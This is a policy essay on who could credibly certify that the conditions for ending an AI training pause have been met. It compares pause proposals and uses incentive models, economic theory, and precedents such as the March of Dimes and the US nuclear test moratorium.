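# Who certifies that the conditions for ending an AI pause have been met

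## What ending an AI pause involves and who could judge it

An AI pause is a halt or a cap on the training of more capable AI systems. It can rest on a treaty between states, a law, a contract between companies, or one company's own choice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023 with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, called for a stop of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Some later proposals run to years or decades, but most still tie the end of the pause to some change in the world, such as a safety method that works or the consent of the public. An exit condition is a change of this kind, stated in advance as a requirement for relaxing or ending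 the pause.

Someone has to examine the evidence and state that the condition for ending the pause has been met, and the people best able to do so usually stand to gain or lose from the answer. An AI company can earn more once training restarts, while a laboratory that depends on grants for safety work during the pause may lose them when it ends.

### Relaxing a pause and ending it

A pause could end in stages. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a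 computer performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would not need approval.

Under such a scheme, the authorities can relax the pause by raising one of the limits or by exempting a class of work. The draft already allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit, if the treaty's technical body supervises them. Ending the pause means abolishing the limits, along with the inspections and the registers of AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes relaxation conditions from termination conditions, which apply to this final step.

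Relaxing the limits is less cautious than it sounds, because tightening them again may not be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems, which takes far more intrusive measures.

A fixed limit on training computation can also become less strict as training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued through a four-year pause, a training run at the limit at the end of the pause would produce a model as capable as one from a run about 80 times larger at the start (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

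Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes that AI companies stop together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. It raises a related concern that companies limited to small models might spend the pause refining their techniques, and that these refinements could combine to produce a sudden jump in capability once the companies regain their computing power. Whoever judges whether to relax the limit therefore has to assess the techniques developed during the pause as well as the new limit.

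### Five jobs

Restarting safely after a pause takes five kinds of work, and it helps to distinguish them even when one organisation does several.

Preparing means using the pause for safety research, better testing, security against theft, and plans for unemployment or misuse. An organisation funded to do this is a preparation body. Producing evidence means finding out how far the preparation has got by testing models and writing up the results. The result may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Some of the evidence may come from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

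The certifier is the person or body that judges the evidence and states whether the exit conditions are met. The decider is the authority that ends or extends the pause, with or without the certifier's agreement. The decider has to weigh questions on which the certifier has no special expertise. For example, Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders may one day compare the risk of a secret superintelligence project abroad with the risk of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A sound report on the state of safety research would not be enough to make that choice. The decider also needs a default rule, which sets what happens to the pause if nobody reaches a decision by the deadline.

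Checking afterwards means watching whether the restarted training behaves as the certifier expected, with the power to stop it again.

In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one body does all these jobs. Several companies sign agreements with the same private auditor, which designs and runs the tests for dangerous capabilities, investigates any failure, gives or withholds permission to resume, and monitors compliance.

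Even an auditor acting in good faith could use tests for skill at computer intrusion that miss a technique a model has learned. The model would pass, and the auditor would let training resume. Later checks would use the same tests and miss the technique again. No one else would have the access needed to notice, and if the auditor discovered the gap, reporting it would mean admitting that its own permission was a mistake.

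Alaga and Schuett nonetheless find this version "particularly promising", because a single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, and because outside testers tend to be less biased than a company's own staff. These are real advantages, but they concern the quality of the evidence and would remain if someone other than the auditor made the decision. In the version of the scheme based on law, a regulator decides on the auditor's recommendation. Staggered review goes further by having different bodies conduct successive reviews at set dates, so that no single body or review determines when the pause ends.

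### What the proposals say

Most calls for a pause describe the halt with some care but cover how it would end in only a phrase. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces in full. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations. The table compares the wording of these texts with that of the two proposals already described.

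| Proposal | What stops | What would end the halt | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months must pass; meanwhile experts and laboratories write protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Nobody for the end of the pause; "independent outside experts" audit and oversee the protocols |
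| Statement of October 2025, text in Hardin | Development of superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody |
| PauseAI, version of October 2024 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Knowledge of how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Nobody for the pause as a whole; an international agency approves individual training runs |
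| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possible conditions: a safety research field with a years-long record of success, consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, a globally monitored development project | Nobody for the conditions; a technical body can change the limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto, and amendments need both countries |
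| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Work on the model that failed its tests and on similar models, and publication of related research | A safety threshold, possibly stricter than the one that triggered the pause | Depends on the version: each developer alone, the developers together, the auditor, or a regulator advised by the auditor |

The 2023 letter uses the criminal courts' standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", which works there because a judge or jury applies it, but the letter provides no equivalent. It also doesn't specify whether training could restart after six months or only once the protocols were ready.

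The 2025 statement drops the letter's set time period but keeps conditions for ending the pause. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, told Hardin's readers that it is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the exit conditions are the main part of the proposal, so the failure to name anyone to judge whether they have been met is a larger gap than it was in the letter.

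PauseAI comes closer to naming a certifier. Its proposed agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve every training run above a certain size. PauseAI's example threshold is a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first time the agency approved a system more powerful than GPT-4, it would in effect relax the pause. PauseAI would allow such training only if its safety "can be guaranteed" and accepts that this may never happen. But the proposal gives nobody the task of stating that this condition has been met in general. A later text by the group, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, sets a similar goal of no superintelligent systems "until or unless we know how to keep them safe", but doesn't specify who "we" are.

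Scher and colleagues present their list as a set of possibilities and say its details are open to debate. Leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Their draft does set a procedure for changing the rules, so the governments on its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would by default judge whether the pause can end. Only Alaga and Schuett make the choice of judge an explicit part of their design. Their proposal is also the narrowest, because one failed set of tests starts the pause and the judge has a particular danger to investigate. They still expect the judge to need discretion, because the decision requires weighing technical, social and organisational factors case by case.

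A developer has since acknowledged the gap. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, a post on AI systems that help to build their successors. According to the post, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It promised talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies, but did not propose an adjudicator.

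### Why the best-informed judge is a problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. For example, a driver who does not know whether the brakes are worn has to rely on a mechanic who makes money by replacing them. The mechanic's advice may be honest, but the driver cannot tell from the advice alone.

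The problem arises only when the agent knows things the principal can't check and also has a stake in the answer. A driver would have little to fear from a mechanic's advice about brakes if she could inspect them herself, or if the mechanic earned the same whatever he recommended. In an AI pause, the principal is the public, or the governments acting for it, and the agents are the people who build, test and study the models, whose work gives them both their knowledge and their stake.

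Self-interest can affect the judgment well before anyone states a verdict. Alaga and Schuett point out that a company testing its own models can, "intentionally or not", run the tests so that the results stay below the danger line. Self-interest can also shift the readiness threshold, the probability of safe resumption above which a judge would end the pause. A judge has a late bias if they have an interest in ending the pause later than the public interest requires, and an early bias if they have an interest in ending it sooner. Adding a supervisor moves the problem along a chain in which voters rely on a legislature, the legislature on a regulator, the regulator on an auditor, and the auditor on the company's own records.

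### The candidates

Six kinds of judge come up in the proposals or follow from them.

- Developers know the models best, having built them and kept the training records. They stand to gain revenue from an early end, though a company in the lead may prefer a longer pause that holds its rivals back.
- Government AI institutes know how to test models and belong to no company. They stand to gain budget and standing from a long pause, or favour from a government that wants growth and a short one.
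- A treaty body would know from its inspections what is happening in many countries at once. It would lose most of its purpose if the pause ended, and it answers to the states that fund it.
- An expert panel knows the research and where specialists disagree, but only sees the evidence that others hand over. Its members may work for AI companies or hold grants that the pause pays for.
- Private auditors know the particular models they have tested. They gain fees, and the next contract may depend on a client who wants to resume.
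- A legislature knows what voters will accept and can lose office over it, but has little technical knowledge of its own. Its members stand to gain from investment and jobs if training restarts, or from looking careful if it does not.

Developers can have a very large financial stake in the decision. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that, days before Anthropic posted about a possible pause, it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. This does not show that the call was insincere, but if Anthropic were the certifier, a great deal of money would depend on its opinion.

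Government institutes have the most explicit support. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that states agree to halt unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control, and that their AI safety institutes judge when that has happened. It favours the institutes because they have specialised knowledge of testing and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories.

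Public ownership removes only one kind of interest. Alaga and Schuett warn that a government may expect its regulator to interpret the rules in industry's favour, and that companies may lobby for weak rules. A public body is captured when industry or politicians steer decisions it should make independently. The Observatory would allow further general-purpose development only if laboratories showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, the limit it says society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can yet confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it, so the regulator could not reliably check such a figure in advance.

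Much depends on who oversees a treaty body. In *Pause World*, Elmore would accept either a body like the United Nations or a treaty between the United States and China alone, and regards even the latter as an improvement in how well the world's people are represented. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body, can recall that person, and pays the budget. So if a technical finding displeased Washington or Beijing, the two governments could jointly remove the official who made it.

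The right judge may also differ between exit conditions. A panel of scientists could report on "broad scientific consensus", but it has no special insight into "strong public buy-in", which a legislature or a referendum could express better. Opinion polls are a cheaper measure. Hardin reports that 64 percent of Americans in a national poll thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute released that poll with its own call for a prohibition, so anyone certifying public consent would want figures from an organisation that is not campaigning on the issue.

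## How a judge's interests move the bar for readiness

Nobody can be certain that a pause is safe to end, so every judge of an exit condition has to decide how confident they need to be. The readiness threshold is that level of confidence, expressed as a probability. A small model using only school algebra shows how far a judge's private stake can shift the threshold.

### The threshold for the public

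Suppose that the world either is ready for training to resume or is not. If it is ready, resuming brings a gain G. If it is not, resuming brings a loss L. Staying paused counts as zero. A judge who puts the probability of readiness at p expects resumption to be worth

pG − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero whenever p is greater than L/(L + G). With G = 1 and L = 9, so that a failed exit costs nine times what a successful one brings, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. A judge acting purely for the public would end the pause at 91 percent and continue it at 89.

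Only the ratio of L to G matters, and people with no stake disagree widely about it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom does a similar calculation in years of life. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below about 97 percent. In the terms used here, L is 40 years, G is 1,360 years and the readiness threshold is about 0.03. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 0.67.

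The statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding AI up, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would make extinction a far greater loss and push the threshold towards 1, so the figure of 0.90 is only an illustration. A certifier can reasonably estimate p from evidence, but the ratio behind the threshold depends on values, so the decider should choose the threshold.

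### Adding a private stake

Suppose the judge runs a preparation body whose grants stop when the pause ends, so it loses R whether or not the world is ready. Its threshold for certifying readiness becomes (L + R)/(L + G), which is 0.95 at R = 0.5 and 1.00 at R = 1. At 1.00 the judge would have to be certain that the world was ready, so in practice it would never certify.

A judge who gains S from resumption, perhaps through shares or fees, has a threshold of (L − S)/(L + G), which is 0.70 when S = 2. At a 70 percent chance of readiness, resuming has an expected value to the public of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0, which the judge's private gain of 2 exactly offsets.

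Blame and credit can have the same effect even when no money changes hands. An official who takes all the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the credit for a successful exit has a threshold of 9/9.1, or 0.989. A developer may collect the whole gain but bear only a tenth of the loss, because most of the harm would fall on other people and bankruptcy limits what it could pay them. Its threshold is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, so it would resume even if success were slightly less likely than failure.

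| Judge | Threshold | Value to the public of resuming at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acts purely for the public | 0.90 | 0 |
| Loses 0.5 when the pause ends | 0.95 | +0.5 |
| Loses 1 when the pause ends | 1.00 (never certifies) | +1.0 |
| Takes all the blame and a tenth of the credit | 0.989 | +0.89 |
| Gains 2 when the pause ends | 0.70 | −2.0 |
| Takes the whole gain and a tenth of the loss | 0.47 | −4.3 |

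A positive number in the last column is a benefit the public forgoes while the judge waits for more certainty. A negative number is expected harm the judge is willing to accept on the public's behalf.

Blocking an exit takes a much smaller stake than forcing one. The preparation body stops certifying once R equals G, however large L is. A judge who profits from resumption would have to gain as much as L, here 9, before approving regardless of the evidence. If L were 99, the public threshold would be 0.99. A gain of 2 would lower the judge's threshold only to 0.97, while a loss of 1 would still rule out any exit.

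The direction of a judge's bias also affects how much the decider can learn from its verdict. If a body with a threshold of 0.95 certifies, the decider can be confident that the body's estimate clears the public's bar. If it refuses, its estimate could be 0.94, which is good enough for the public, or 0.30. A refusal from a judge with a threshold of 0.70 is strong evidence against resuming, but an approval could reflect an estimate of 0.75 or 0.99.

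The model leaves out a good deal. Readiness comes in degrees, and the world could be ready for a slightly higher training limit but not for the end of all limits. The stakes R and S may be hard to observe or to express in the same units as the public's gains. The model also assumes that judges assess the evidence honestly and differ only in their thresholds, but a judge with a stake may also overestimate or underestimate p. Finally, it values staying paused at zero, although it isn't. If other countries are training in secret or better methods are making the limit less strict, continuing the pause does harm D, and the proper threshold falls to (L − D)/(L + G). A harm of 2 would lower an entirely honest judge's threshold to 0.70, the same as that of the judge with a private gain of 2.

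### Why honest caution can look like self-interest

In the model, the decision is also now or never, although a judge can usually wait and learn more. Suppose another year of testing would show for certain whether the world is ready, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. The judge would then resume only if the world is ready, so waiting is worth 0.9p. Resuming at once is worth p − 9(1 − p), which is higher only when p exceeds 0.989.

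This is exactly the threshold of the official who takes all the blame and a tenth of the credit. An outside observer can't tell a careful judge who expects to learn a lot next year from one protecting a career. Similarly, a judge with no stake would hold out for 0.95, as the body with R = 0.5 does, if a year of perfect testing reduced the gain by 47 percent.

They differ in what the extra time is expected to find. Real tests miss things, so suppose the year's work would expose only some of the cases in which the world is not ready. For a judge exactly at the public threshold, waiting is worthwhile if the share of these cases that the tests would catch is larger than the share of the gain that the delay would lose. For example, if a year's delay would lose a tenth of the gain, it is worthwhile if the tests would catch more than a tenth of the hidden failures. This requirement is easy to meet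 early in a pause, when the testers have many new methods to try. It gets harder once several rounds have found nothing new, and a judge who then asks for another year without naming a new test has a weaker case.

Waiting can also make the world readier if safety research makes progress in the meantime. How much readier depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under about 1 percent and reach each milestone no more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not overtake it. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. The paper uses a rate of progress fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that rate, with all the company's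 computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months allowed for development. If safety research were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months and the company could not meet both limits.

A preparation body would be a natural choice to estimate how productive safety work is during a pause, but it has an interest in the answer. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because with very fast progress the danger soon falls and with very slow progress waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is fairly slow but still enough to justify more time. A body that wanted the pause to last would therefore have most reason to report slow, steady progress. An honest body might well report the same thing, so the decider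 needs some evidence on the rate from people whose funding doesn't depend on it.

### Advice from a biased expert

So far this section has assumed that the judge's threshold settles the matter, but a decider who knows about the judge's bias can allow for it. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) shows that whether this works depends on the direction of the bias. In its model, a manager has to choose when to take an irreversible step, and an expert knows the right moment but would prefer a different one. The expert can recommend waiting or acting at any time. The manager cannot pay the expert for better advice or commit to following it.

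In one of the paper's examples, restated in months, the right date falls between month 12 and month 24, with every date equally likely. The expert knows the right date but would prefer to act six weeks after it.

This late-biased expert keeps recommending delay until six weeks after the right date, then recommends acting. The manager then realises that the best moment has passed and acts immediately, because more delay would make things worse. The expert gets the preferred date and so has no reason to distort the advice further. The decision comes six weeks late but otherwise follows what the expert knows. If the expert is still recommending delay halfway through month 23, the manager acts anyway, because the right date must now be close.

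Now suppose the expert wants to act six weeks early. The manager hears the recommendation, works out that the right date is six weeks off, and waits. The expert foresees this and recommends acting even sooner, and the manager discounts the advice more heavily. In the end, the expert can credibly convey only which of two blocks of time contains the right date, one nine months long and the other three. The manager then misses the right date by an average of about 1.9 months, against 1.3 months with the late-biased expert and 3 months with no advice.

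Whether the manager should delegate the decision also depends on the direction of the expert's bias. If the expert prefers to act later than the manager would, a manager who keeps the decision and listens to the expert does as well as one who could commit in advance to the best possible rule, so delegating adds nothing. If the expert prefers to act earlier, delegating can help when the bias is small, because the manager accepts a slightly worse date in return for full use of the expert's knowledge. Keeping control until a set point and then delegating works better still. An earlier version, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko's 2015 working paper, concluded that firms should never delegate the closing of a plant but might delegate the launch of a product.

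For a preparation body, ending an AI pause is like closing a plant, and for a developer it is like launching a product. But the argument for delegating to an expert biased toward acting early holds only when the bias is small, and a developer that would resume at 0.47 when the public needs 0.90 has a large one.

The theory fits an AI pause best when the expert is late-biased, meaning that they prefer a later decision. If a laboratory that depends on pause funding says the work is done, the decision-maker has good reason to act on that. Grenadier and colleagues also find that this kind of expert speaks up sooner if the decision-maker might discover the truth independently, because holding back is then less likely to work. A small outside testing team could therefore shorten the delay even in years when it found nothing.

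Other assumptions in the model also don't fit an AI pause. The model assumes that the expert knows the right date from the start, but safety researchers are still finding out. It also assumes that the manager knows which way the expert leans and by how much, but a government may not know whether a leading AI company wants the pause to end or wants it to hold back rivals. In the worked example, acting a month too early is as bad as acting a month too late, which is an implausible assumption for superintelligence.

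The biggest difference between the example and a pause is that the example guarantees the right date to start will come by month 24, which allows the manager to overrule an expert who keeps recommending delay. A pause may have no such date, because a reliable safety method might never come. The paper also covers a similar case, in which the least promising projects are never worth starting. The manager's cut-off then disappears and, unless the expert's bias is very large, the best policy is to wait for as long as the expert advises. In a pause, the decider would then have no date after which it could safely treat the preparation body's silence as consent.

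### Who runs the research and who approves

An expert's advice depends on the research behind it, so somebody has to decide when enough research has been done. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study this decision in *Research and the Approval Process*, with drug regulation as their main case. In their model, a company pays for trials whose results are public, and it profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. An evaluator gains G from approving a good drug and loses L from approving a bad one. An evaluator who had to decide immediately would approve if the probability that the drug is good were at least L/(L + G), the same formula as the public threshold above.

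The paper compares three ways of dividing power between the company and the evaluator. In the one that most favours the company, it applies once and the evaluator can only accept or refuse. The company stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches the evaluator's threshold. If research is free, everyone starts out believing the chance of readiness is 0.45, and the threshold is 0.90, the company can win approval half the time. It gets approval in every case where the world is ready and in one in eleven of the cases where it isn't. The losses from the wrong approvals cancel the gains from the correct ones, so the evaluator is no better off than if it had refused everything.

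An evaluator that can always ask for further tests gains more power. Because it doesn't pay for the tests, it asks for more evidence than the simple threshold requires. The company then gives up sooner when early results are disappointing, and some good drugs never reach patients.

In the third arrangement, the evaluator fixes its standard before research begins. The best standard to announce is stricter than the simple threshold but more lenient than what the evaluator would demand if it could keep asking for more. The company does more research because it knows in advance what standard it must meet, and both sides end up better off than when the evaluator can keep asking.

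Once the evidence is in, the evaluator wants to break its promise and demand another round of evidence. In an AI pause, even a certifier with no financial interest would therefore be tempted to tighten an exit condition just as it was about to be met. Writing the condition down in advance helps only if something stops the certifier from adding to it.

Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is free and delay harmless, society does best when the evaluator sets the standard in advance, and testing continues until the answer is certain. But if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better with the arrangement that favours the company, because an evaluator who ignores the company's costs and profits rejects too many good drugs and approves others too late.

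The result depends on counting the company's profit as a benefit to society on top of the evaluator's gain. In the threshold model, society's own threshold would then be 0.70, matching that of the judge who gains 2 from resumption, so that judge would serve the public interest well. Before treating a developer's profit as a source of bias, the decider therefore needs to know whether G already includes it. Revenue won from a competitor adds nothing to society's total gain, but a useful new product does.

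Several of the paper's assumptions do not carry over to an AI pause:

- In the model the party doing the research always gains from approval. During a pause, much of the research falls to preparation bodies that may lose from it. They have no reason to stop testing at the threshold and apply, and may prefer to go on testing well past it.
- The company pays for its own trials, which is why a high bar discourages it. A preparation body spends grant money, so a high bar may bring it more work.
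- Results are truthful and public. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on researchers who need an evaluator's approval, the experimenters let the researchers manipulate which subjects entered the sample. The researchers did so much as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to, while the evaluators' behaviour departed significantly from the predictions.
- The two sides start with the same estimate of the odds. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger before any test begins.
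- Approval is irreversible. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, relax this assumption by allowing an approval to be withdrawn when later evidence turns out badly, as happens with drug recalls. Governments could withdraw a modest rise in the training limit in the same way. They might not be able to undo the release of a system that causes a catastrophe merely by running.

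Some of the evidence a judge wants may also be unavailable until training resumes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as the technology grows. A full pause allows only learning by waiting, so a judge who insists on seeing how more capable models behave may be asking for something the pause forbids.

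Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap that rises in steps based on what the regulator itself has learned, so the regulator doesn't have to ask the company for its honest opinion. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper of theirs, observes that the people best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with the regulator about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report what they believe. Under the cap, a company with private bad news can go more slowly than the rules allow, which benefits the public by keeping open the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the public does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever else the company knows. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later, whereas it would be tempted to abandon a standard fixed in advance.

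The proof assumes that the company still suffers when the technology turns out to be harmful, even though it puts more weight on gains than the public does. It also takes the regulator's knowledge as given. A regulator that learned nothing during the pause would have no new information to justify raising the cap, and if it relied on the company for that information, the company's interests would again influence the decision through the evidence it supplied.

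## When funding depends on the pause continuing

In the threshold model, a preparation body that loses its grants when an AI pause ends asks for more certainty than the public needs. The evidence on whether real organisations behave this way comes mostly from studies of government departments, and the rest comes from a few earlier pauses in other fields.

### Do public bodies seek bigger budgets?

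The American economist William Niskanen made the classic argument that officials try to maximize their budgets in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Friedman explains the mechanism in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. Officials who control more money are more important, so they want the largest budget they can get. The legislature knows what each amount of work is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the work costs. The bureau therefore finds the largest programme that costs slightly less than it is worth to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

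Suppose a government wants to buy safety research during an AI pause, and a preparation body offers programmes lasting one to five years. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Length of programme | Worth to the government | True cost | Cost the body claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 years | 10 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 3 years | 12 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 4 years | 13 | 12 | 12 |
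| 5 years | 13.5 | 15 | 15 |

By the body's figures, four years leaves the government 1 better off and no other length leaves it more than 0.5 better off, so the government buys four years. If it had known the true costs, it would have bought two years and been 4 better off. The body can bring this about without saying anything false about how dangerous AI is, as long as it is the only source of cost estimates for the work.

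The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, made the first direct tests. Niskanen's model implies that governments will appear to buy much more of a service when its price falls, and it limits how agencies' demand for staff can respond to wages. Existing research on government activity supported neither prediction. Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, collected appraisals of the theory's first two decades. *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, calls the overall record "mixed". According to the post, the theory is hard to test because a bureau's budget depends on how closely the legislature supervises it, so a modest budget could mean that officials didn't seek more or that the legislature was strict.

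By 1975, according to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *Niskanen*, Niskanen had revised his theory, replacing the total budget with the discretionary budget, the money left after a bureau covers the minimum cost of its work. A preparation body that wanted this surplus would not need a longer pause if it could get a generous grant for a short one. In *Пересмотр* ("Reassessment"), Niskanen (1996) called the framework of his 1971 book clearly incomplete.

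The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a different account of what senior officials want, which he called bureau-shaping. A large budget often passes through an agency to contractors and grant holders, while a large staff brings risks and management problems. He therefore expected senior officials to prefer small, elite agencies that do interesting work close to political power, and to hand routine delivery to others.

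In *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) tested the idea in long interviews with senior British civil servants about the agencies that took over delivery work from government departments. They judged it a significant advance on budget maximisation, but flawed. Shaw (2004) found that it explained the structure of reforms in New Zealand and the motives of some senior officials, but not the variety of officials' motives or the influence of ministers.

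If Dunleavy is right, the people running an AI safety institute might care little about how much grant money they hand out and a lot about being the people the prime minister consults. Their bias toward certifying late would come from their status as judges of the pause, and cutting the grants budget would not remove it. The laboratories that live on those grants would still have a financial motive for delay, and they may be the ones reporting how far the research has got.

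There is also evidence that senior officials don't want more money. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) used survey answers to show that senior American federal officials tended to prefer less government spending than the general public did, even in their own departments' fields. But it is easier to say in a survey that spending is too high than to recommend closing one's own organisation, and none of these studies looked at a body that could influence when its own funding would end.

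### A charity that lost its disease

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, faced a similar situation. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity in 1938 to fight polio, and its grants funded Jonas Salk, who developed the first effective vaccine. According to the March of Dimes' own history, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the 1954 field trial. Regulators licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Annual cases then fell from tens of thousands to a handful.

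The foundation had funded the discovery that removed its reason to exist. In July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced a new mission, the prevention of birth defects. By the charity's account he had been preparing the move for five years, so he would have started before the field trial. A charity is likely to exaggerate its leaders' foresight in its own history, but the dates of the trial and the licence leave little time for any attempt to delay the vaccine.

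Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* describes how the foundation, when it changed its mission, first broadened its aims and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered after narrowing its aims to birth defects. So the leaders of a preparation body have some reason to fear the end of a pause, even if they expect the body to find other work afterwards. They would fear it less if their funder had agreed on the next mission in advance.

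The conflict of interest was easier to guard against in the polio case than it would be in an AI pause. Anyone could see whether children were still catching polio, so the foundation could not have hidden its success for long. If a method for controlling advanced AI worked, there might be no visible change, and outsiders would depend on the researchers to tell them. The foundation also could not decide whether the vaccine was ready, because the vaccine needed a government licence.

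### The nuclear test moratorium

The organisations paid to make the American moratorium on nuclear testing workable also report each year on whether it can continue. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion on 23 September 1992. Until then its weapons laboratories relied on underground tests to certify warheads. In 1993, at the direction of the President and Congress, the Department of Energy created the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaces those tests with inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulations.

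Three laboratories do most of the scientific work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive parts of the warheads, and Sandia is responsible for the other components. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, runs the programme and oversees the laboratories.

President Clinton ordered the yearly assessment in 1995, while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Under a condition known as Safeguard F, the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty, after consulting Congress, if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium remained national policy, and in 2002 Congress wrote the assessment into law.

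The moratorium can end if there is a technical need to test, and the heads of the three laboratories help to judge whether there is one. The stewardship programme exists because testing stopped. A director who reported that only a test explosion could settle a problem would cast doubt on the programme that pays much of the laboratory's staff.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure in detail. Each cycle takes about 14 months. The laboratories take weapons from the stockpile at random, dismantle them and test the parts. For each factor that could make a warhead fail, Los Alamos and Livermore estimate how far it is from the point of failure (the margin) and how uncertain that estimate is. The margin has to be sufficiently larger than the uncertainty. The two laboratories check their computer models against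 data from the old underground tests.

Each director then writes a personal report, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters that would use the weapons. The two secretaries must pass these reports to the President unaltered, along with their own conclusions, and the President must forward everything to Congress. Under the current law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, if the President misses the 15 March deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of the month. The reports are classified, so outside scientists cannot check them.

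The law also requires each laboratory to have a red team of experts, including some from both of the other laboratories, to challenge its conclusions. GAO found that red team members could question staff without warning management, and that some were retired employees, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budget of their own and no resources to run experiments or collect data. At Los Alamos, the red team's findings went only to the director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories shared theirs more widely with staff.

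A red team of this sort is a good defence against one laboratory's mistakes or pride. It does much less against an interest that all three laboratories share, since its members mostly work, or used to work, for organisations that the same programme funds. The law allows the head of NNSA to create a stronger check, called "dual validation teams", but does not require it. These teams would come from the rival design laboratory, with access to all the test data and a duty to run independent calculations and experiments.

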